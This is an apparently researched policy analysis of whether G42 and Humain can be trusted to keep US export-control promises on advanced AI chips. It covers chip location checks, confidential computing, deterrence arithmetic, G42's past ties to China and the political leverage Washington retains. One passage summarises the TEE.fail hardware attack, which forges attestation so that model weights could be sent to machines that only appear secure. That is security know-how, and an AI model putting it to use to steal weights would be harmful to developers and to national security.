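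Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could estimate a chip's location in this way. Customers choose whether to install it, so it helps an honest operator prove that its chips are in place, but a smuggler would leave it off. A chip that doesn't respond may have been smuggled to China, but it may also be broken or in storage. A thief who extracted a chip's secret key could put the key in a small device in Abu Dhabi and ship the chip elsewhere.

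Even perfect location checks wouldn't have revealed anything unusual in the Malaysian case, because the chips were where they were supposed to be. These checks help protect against chips being diverted, but they are almost irrelevant to someone renting computing time on them.

Confidential computing is meant to protect the tenant from the operator. The chips encrypt data whenever it leaves their protected area, so even an administrator with full control of the server can't read it. Before a developer sends its weights, the hardware produces a signed statement identifying the chip and the software it is running. The developer releases the decryption key only if the statement is correct. In principle, OpenAI could run a model in a G42 building without having to trust every G42 technician.

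In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. They recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, which let them forge the signed statements, and showed that this could also undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. A developer could then send its weights to a machine that only appeared to be secure.

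The attack requires physical access, and Intel and AMD say their products aren't designed to resist physical attacks. That exception may be acceptable for a developer in California renting from a reputable cloud company. It matters more in a foreign data centre, where the operator's staff can open the servers and the host government might order them to. So although confidential computing is meant to reduce the need to trust people, it makes guards, locks and staff screening more important for protecting weights.

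Encryption also makes monitoring harder. If a tenant encrypts everything, the operator can't inspect the code to see whether the tenant is training a recommender system or a language model. As a compromise, the protected hardware could sign a short statement about the job, giving details such as the number of operations and the type of program, without revealing the data. Such statements could support the kind of tracking that G42 proposes, but someone would have to design the software and persuade tenants to accept it.

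No published method is sufficient against a determined state. RAND's 2024 study identified 38 ways to attack model weights and defined five levels of security. The highest is meant to withstand the most capable states when theft is a top priority for them. RAND concluded that nobody could yet reach that level and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The 2025 studies improve individual defences but also show how much each depends on the others.

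### Whose models run in the Gulf?

In November 2025 Microsoft wrote that it was using its advanced chips in the UAE to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source developers and Microsoft. This implies that at least some leading closed models were running there, with their weights on site. But Microsoft didn't list the models, and a cloud company can offer a model in one country while running it in another.

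Stargate UAE, where OpenAI will be the main tenant, is not yet in regular service. Saudi Arabia's Humain began hosting two OpenAI models in August 2025, but anyone can download their weights, so the weights did not need protecting from theft. In November 2025, Elon Musk's xAI announced that it would build a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain. That data centre could hold much more valuable weights.

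No developer appears to have published security terms for a specific Gulf site. Microsoft called the safeguards in its 2025 licences stringent but did not publish them, and it has not needed such a licence for new chips since the July 2026 rule. OpenAI has not said publicly whether it will train its best models at Stargate UAE or only run them there, who will hold the decryption keys, or how fast data may leave the site.

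The companies publish general security policies, some of which state their limits. The standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 was meant to stop most attackers, including organised criminals and ordinary insiders. It explicitly did not cover employees recruited by a state, or state programmes that specifically target the company.

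## Do operators and host governments have reason to keep their promises?

Almost every safeguard in an AI data centre depends on the operator. G42 hires its own testers, keeps its own logs and would run the display that American officials would use to track its chips. It therefore matters whether G42, its employees and the Emirati government would gain or lose by cheating.

### When is a promise credible?

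A promise is credible if the chance of getting caught, times the loss that follows, exceeds the gain from breaking it. Getting caught doesn't always lead to punishment, so it helps to split the chance in two. Let *d* be the chance that Washington discovers a breach, *e* the chance that it then acts, *L* the loss to whoever broke the promise, and *G* the gain. The promise is credible if

*d* × *e* × *L* > *G*

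Suppose an operator rents 2,400 H100s to a barred Chinese company for a year. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, the rent is $42 million. The operator could have earned most of that by renting the same chips to someone else, so its gain from cheating is only the extra that the Chinese company pays. The table gives the chance of punishment (*d* × *e*) above which cheating stops being worthwhile.

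| Loss if punished | Chinese customer pays 10 percent extra | Chinese customer pays double |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 42 percent | No chance is high enough |
| $100 million | 4.2 percent | 42 percent |
| $1 billion | 0.42 percent | 4.2 percent |

A front company in Southeast Asia belongs in the top row or above it, because its owners can close it and register another. G42 belongs near the bottom. A billion dollars is only about 3 percent of the cost of Stargate UAE.

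The gain would be larger if the chips would otherwise be idle. That doesn't seem to be a problem yet. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in November 2025 that the company had been close to running out of computing capacity in the UAE, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025). But Just Security sees some signs of weaker demand in the Gulf for the best chips.

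Even for a company as large as G42, the result depends heavily on *e*, the chance that Washington acts on a violation it discovers. If Washington has a 30 percent chance of discovering the double-price deal and *e* is 50 percent, a $1 billion penalty has an expected cost of $150 million, far more than the $42 million gain. If *e* is only 10 percent, the expected cost falls to $30 million and the deal is profitable.

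### The company, its staff and the state

G42 has a lot to lose from a deliberate breach. A preliminary US–UAE deal in May 2025 envisaged 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, according to Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* (2026). CSIS points out that China can't currently offer a comparable package of chips, models and cloud services at scale. The alternatives to Nvidia that G42 has considered, such as AMD and Cerebras, are American too. Even after filling its data centres, G42 would still depend on the US for replacement parts and, within a few years, newer chips.

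The war with Iran may have left G42 with less to lose by breaking its promises, because it may have made the company's campus less profitable. In Just Security, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that a six-month delay, higher construction costs and war insurance would probably push the returns on an Emirati data centre below those on an American one.

An employee has different incentives from G42, because an employee who leaks a model keeps the bribe while the company loses its chip supply. If a technician is paid $500,000 to copy a model and has a 5 percent chance of being punished, the punishment must be at least as bad as losing $10 million to deter the theft. Prison may be that bad, but most of the UAE's skilled workers are foreigners, who can leave the country before anyone notices the theft. One workforce report cited by Just Security estimated that only about 15 percent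 of the country's AI talent had studied there. Limiting what one person can copy is therefore more dependable than threatening punishment.

Employees could also report a breach that their managers had ordered, which would raise *d*. But at G42 they would be accusing a company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, and most of them need a residence permit to live in the country.

The Emirati government is the hardest of the three to deter. It could order G42 to admit someone to the server hall, hand over a tenant's data or give a friendly country's company an account. Managers at most companies might resist such an order to protect the business, but at G42, Sheikh Tahnoun could give the order as national security adviser and receive it as chairman. One advantage of this arrangement is that he would bear much of G42's losses himself, because his private investment firm is its parent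 company, according to Axios.

The state's gain from breaking its promises is also hard to estimate. China is the UAE's largest trading partner, with $82 billion of non-oil trade in 2023 by the UAE's count, and CSIS describes continued co-operation between them on 5G, drones and other military technology. Beijing could offer weapons or diplomatic help, which a fine on G42 wouldn't offset. But the UAE relies on the United States for its defence, especially since Iran began firing missiles and drones at it.

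The Emirati state has used technology companies for spying before. CSIS cites Wired's reporting that the government and DarkMatter, a company it controlled, carried out hacking and mass surveillance of journalists and activists. DarkMatter dissolved after a scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed much of it. This history is some evidence that the state would order a company to spy if it saw a reason to, but poor evidence that it would help China now, because the earlier spying wasn't done for China.

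### G42's history with China

G42 built its older data centres partly with Huawei equipment, invested in Chinese technology companies and worked with Chinese biotech firms. The Biden administration had flagged the company as a national security risk (Confino, 2023).

The most serious allegation goes back to 2022. According to Il Foglio, the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that US intelligence had concluded that G42 gave Huawei technology that China then used to improve its PL-15 and PL-17 missiles. The Foundation for American Innovation says the technology allegedly extended the range of air-to-air missiles. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory".

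The intelligence is still secret, so outsiders can't judge how strong it was. It is also unclear whose technology was involved, because the Senate Democrats call it American but the headline of the Financial Times article they cite refers to "UAE technology". If it was Emirati, G42 may not have broken any American export rule. The Biden administration considered putting G42 on the Entity List but later let Microsoft ship advanced chips to the UAE, so officials either doubted the allegation or thought they could manage the risk.

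Even if the allegation is true, the transfer came before G42 promised to leave China. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said, "We cannot work with both sides." A senior G42 representative told CSIS that the company had "willingly" sold its stakes in ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and in the hardware makers xFusion and Honor the month before. In February 2024 G42's investment arm, 42X Fund, said it had sold everything it held in China.

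Five months later Bloomberg reported that Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over G42's Chinese investments. Sheikh Tahnoun, G42's chairman, also oversees Lunate, so he still had charge of them.

The transfer of the ByteDance stake is a bad sign because G42 seems to have kept to the wording of its promises while leaving the underlying relationship largely in place. A company that treats a ban on Chinese customers in the same way could accept a Singaporean tenant with a Chinese owner. Still, the transfer broke no published promise, and a small stake in ByteDance doesn't give ByteDance access to a server in Abu Dhabi.

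CSIS gives two further, weaker reasons for doubt. Lunate sells a fund that holds shares in Alibaba and Xiaomi, but it is an index fund, so it buys whatever is in the index. China also did not publicly complain when G42 removed its Chinese hardware, although it has retaliated against other countries for similar steps. CSIS thinks this could point to a quiet understanding, but China may equally have decided that a dispute with a big trading partner wasn't worth it.

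The equipment G42 discarded is the best evidence that it meant at least part of what it said. Its representatives valued the equipment at $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though one admitted that much of it had already depreciated considerably. Few companies would give up even half that much for show. The purge is consistent with self-interest, since G42 dealt with China while that was profitable and stopped when the deals began to threaten its supply of American chips.

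### Who vouches for G42?

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic growth, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge after thorough due diligence, G42 had cut its ties to China. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026) reports that he also called G42's planned monitoring display "unprecedented". Helberg may have seen evidence that the public hasn't, but he was also defending chip sales that his own government had approved.

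In the July 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register, BIS justified its trust in the UAE partly by praising the country's export controls and calling it a regional leader in applying them. Most of the other reasons concern the alliance: the UAE became a Major Defense Partner of the United States in 2024, is the largest US trading partner in the Middle East, and helped in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. These are good reasons to think the UAE values American friendship, but they are little help in judging who rents chips in Abu Dhabi.

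Smith, who sits on G42's board, said in November 2025 that the company should one day get its own export licences, and that officials would trust it more once they knew what it had done. Microsoft also has audit rights over how G42 uses its technology, according to TNW, and has committed $15.2 billion to the UAE between 2023 and the end of the decade. A scandal would damage Microsoft's business with the US government, so Microsoft has good reason to prevent a breach but much less reason to announce one. The "very strict conditions" Smith mentioned, in a remark quoted by Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*, were those on Microsoft's licences, not G42's.

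Unsurprisingly, G42's executives are confident. Peng said in January 2026 that the company had spent over two years building a "solid track record", as quoted in the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's subsidiary Core42, expects the July rule to improve security and considers some of the criticism inaccurate.

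Paragraph 13 of the 2025 guidelines, on ownership and links to China, would have given BIS a more independent way to judge the company. A serious review of G42 would have had to cover the other organisations its chairman oversees, including Lunate. But BIS has probably never applied the paragraph to anyone.

### What the critics say

Pentagon officials doubted in 2024 that G42 would fully separate from China, according to a Bloomberg article carried by TechCentral. G42 had hired an outside auditor to check whether it was removing Chinese equipment from its supply chain, and some American officials worried that the auditor's large fee created a conflict of interest.

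Congress had similar concerns. Axios reported that the House committee on China found G42 had "extensive ties" to Chinese firms involved in surveillance and military research. *Trump Administration Considers Large Chip Sale to Emirati A.I. Firm G42*, a New York Times article reposted by Visit in Rajasthan, says a congressional committee also urged the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42, partly because it employed people from Chinese companies with government connections. G42 denies any connection to China's government or military, according to the same article. Most of these complaints date from before or during the clean-up, so they don't show that it failed.

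Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy write that with the July 2026 rule, Washington gave up its oversight of G42 and got no visible security commitment in return. Before the rule, BIS could refuse the next shipment if G42 broke a condition. Afterwards, G42 could buy as many chips as it could pay for, and the UAE appears to have promised nothing new about China.

This seems right on the public record, although G42 had already offered its monitoring system in February, and the two governments may have made private commitments. The paper also warned that the limits on Chinese remote access had disappeared along with the licences. BIS restored part of that protection in November with its rule on remote access, which also applies to G42, but it did not restore any duty to guard, test or report.

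Chris McGuire, who led White House policy on chip exports under Biden, fears that the UAE will become "a back door for China", Il Foglio reports. The test gives some support to a milder version of this fear. G42 has little financial reason to give China access, but the state behind it might one day have a political reason, and Washington would now find such access harder to detect.

### What leverage does Washington still have?

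BIS can take G42 off the approved list. It issued the July rule without advance notice or public comment, since the export control statute doesn't require either for such rules, and it could presumably remove G42 just as quickly. New chips would then need licences again. Chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep running, so removal would hurt a company that still plans to expand much more than one that has finished building.

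G42's approval also expires on 6 April 2027. G42 can apply to stay on the list even if it is still Emirati, so Il Foglio overstates when it describes the date as a deadline for G42 to become American. The expiry gives the Commerce Secretary an opportunity to attach conditions, such as chip counts or tests by an outside firm.

A harsher option is to add G42 to the Entity List, which would cut it off from nearly all American technology. G42 also has property within reach of American courts. Core42 has taken 20 megawatts in a Minneapolis office building, according to Bloomberg Government's *UAE’s AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026), though that is small next to a 5-gigawatt campus. The UAE's investments in the United States are far larger. BIS puts them at more than $1 trillion, but it is hard to imagine the United States seizing them over a data centre.

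Small penalties may deter better than huge ones if they are more likely to be imposed. If Washington caught G42 breaking a promise, a 50 percent chance of a $200 million fine would mean an expected loss of $100 million, while a 5 percent chance of a ban costing G42 $1 billion would mean an expected loss of $50 million. Asked in 2024 how the United States would enforce G42's promises, the White House adviser Tarun Chhabra said it would "vary by context". He mentioned diplomatic talks and pressure from American suppliers, but G42 could not calculate the cost of either in advance.

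### Would an American G42 be safer?

Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company, mostly owned by American investors. According to TNW, Bloomberg reported in early September 2026 that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another possibility was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 declined to comment on confidential talks. An article by the business news service AGBI, republished by Century, said the plans were at an early stage, and no decision appears to have become public since.

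A holding company registered in Delaware but still run by Sheikh Tahnoun would change little. An American majority owner that appointed the managers would raise *L*, because US prosecutors could reach its people and assets. It would also bring G42 more clearly under the Cloud Act of 2018, which, as Semafor explains, makes American technology companies hand over customer information in criminal investigations even if they store it abroad. American investigators could then find out who was renting chips in Abu Dhabi, which would raise *d*.

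The Emirati government may not like that. Semafor traces G42's work on secure systems partly to the UAE's view that the Cloud Act eroded its control over its own data.

American ownership would not remove every risk. The buildings would still be in the UAE, where the government could send police into them. American owners can also be dishonest. Prosecutors say a co-founder of Super Micro, a Californian company, helped run the largest alleged smuggling scheme. And the listings of the eight American companies on the UAE list have no expiry date. If BIS moved G42 into that group, Washington would gain legal power over G42's owners but lose the regular occasion to review the company's behaviour.

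### Would Washington punish a breach?

Four days before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoun agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million. The Wall Street Journal revealed the deal a year later, according to Semafor's *UAE royal took stake in Trump family firm, WSJ reports* (2026). Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front, and entities belonging to the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, received at least $31 million.

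The June 2026 report by Senate Democrats describes close ties between the Trump family and G42 through World Liberty. Peng and G42's general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board, and another G42 executive became its strategic adviser while keeping his job at G42. MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoun also leads, used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Bloomberg estimated that the Trump family could earn about $30 million a year from that money.

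The report lists ten decisions since then that favoured the UAE, including the chip approvals, as possible signs of a "pay to play" scheme. It relies mostly on press reports and doesn't show that the investment caused any of the decisions. Some of the decisions have other obvious explanations. The withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule, for example, benefited nearly every country that wanted chips.

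A World Liberty spokesman said that Trump and Witkoff "had no involvement in the deal" and that it brought no influence over policy. The New American's *UAE Royal's Investment in Trump Crypto Firm Preceded Major U.S. AI Chip* quotes the statement and reports that the White House also dismissed concerns about a conflict of interest. Helberg told Congress that the United States wants to export AI chips, so the UAE got nothing it couldn't have had without the deal. TNW notes that nobody has found improper conduct by any party.

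The credibility of G42's promises depends on what US officials would do if an inspector reported that some of the chips Washington approved had gone missing. They would have to recommend punishing a company whose chairman is a business partner of the president's family. Some might hesitate without anyone asking them to, and G42 might expect them to. Either the hesitation or the expectation of it would weaken the deterrent, even if the original deal was entirely proper.

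Washington would have other reasons to hesitate. The UAE is a wartime ally, and OpenAI and Microsoft depend on G42's buildings. BIS may also lack the staff to prove a case. The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm with History of Tech* (2026) reports that the agency's chief calls enforcement understaffed. Just Security reports that the Commerce Department held up chip approvals partly to press the UAE on its investment pledges. If so, Washington was using the threat of withholding chips to get money as well as security, and a government that invests enough may expect some tolerance of security lapses.

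The record before 2025 is mixed. Washington never put G42 on the Entity List, despite the missile intelligence. But it slowed licences for the whole Gulf, and the threat of delay got G42 to give up its Huawei equipment without Washington having to carry out a harsher threat.

G42 also has to consider later presidents. A breach in 2027 could be discovered under an administration with no ties to Sheikh Tahnoun and good reason to punish his company as a warning to others. Leber and colleagues think the July rule may not survive a change of leadership in Washington. The prospect of a less friendly administration is probably the best reason to expect G42 to keep its promises even if it thinks the current one would ignore a breach.

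### Saudi Arabia on the same test

In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the same number of chips for Saudi Arabia's Humain as for G42 (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). Humain's chairman, like G42's, is at the top of the government. He is the crown prince, who also chairs the sovereign wealth fund that owns Humain, so the company would be no more likely than G42 to resist a government order.

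Under the present rules, Humain has more to lose from a breach than G42. It still needs a licence for every batch of advanced chips, and it wants many. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* gives Humain's target as 6 gigawatts by 2034, and a company press release mentioned 600,000 chips over three years. If BIS became suspicious, it could stop answering Humain's applications. It would have to change a published rule or wait until April to put the same pressure on G42.

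The temptation to break promises may also be greater in Saudi Arabia. Semafor reports that the country has kept warmer ties to Chinese firms than the UAE has, so it has more potential customers for forbidden computing time and more Chinese partners to offend by refusing. Humain is too new to have a record like G42's. There seems to be no public allegation against it comparable to the one about missile intelligence, but it also hasn't given up anything as expensive as G42's Huawei hardware.

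Leber and colleagues expect Saudi Arabia to ask for the treatment the UAE got in July. If BIS agreed to the same terms, the security conditions on Humain's chips would probably lapse too.
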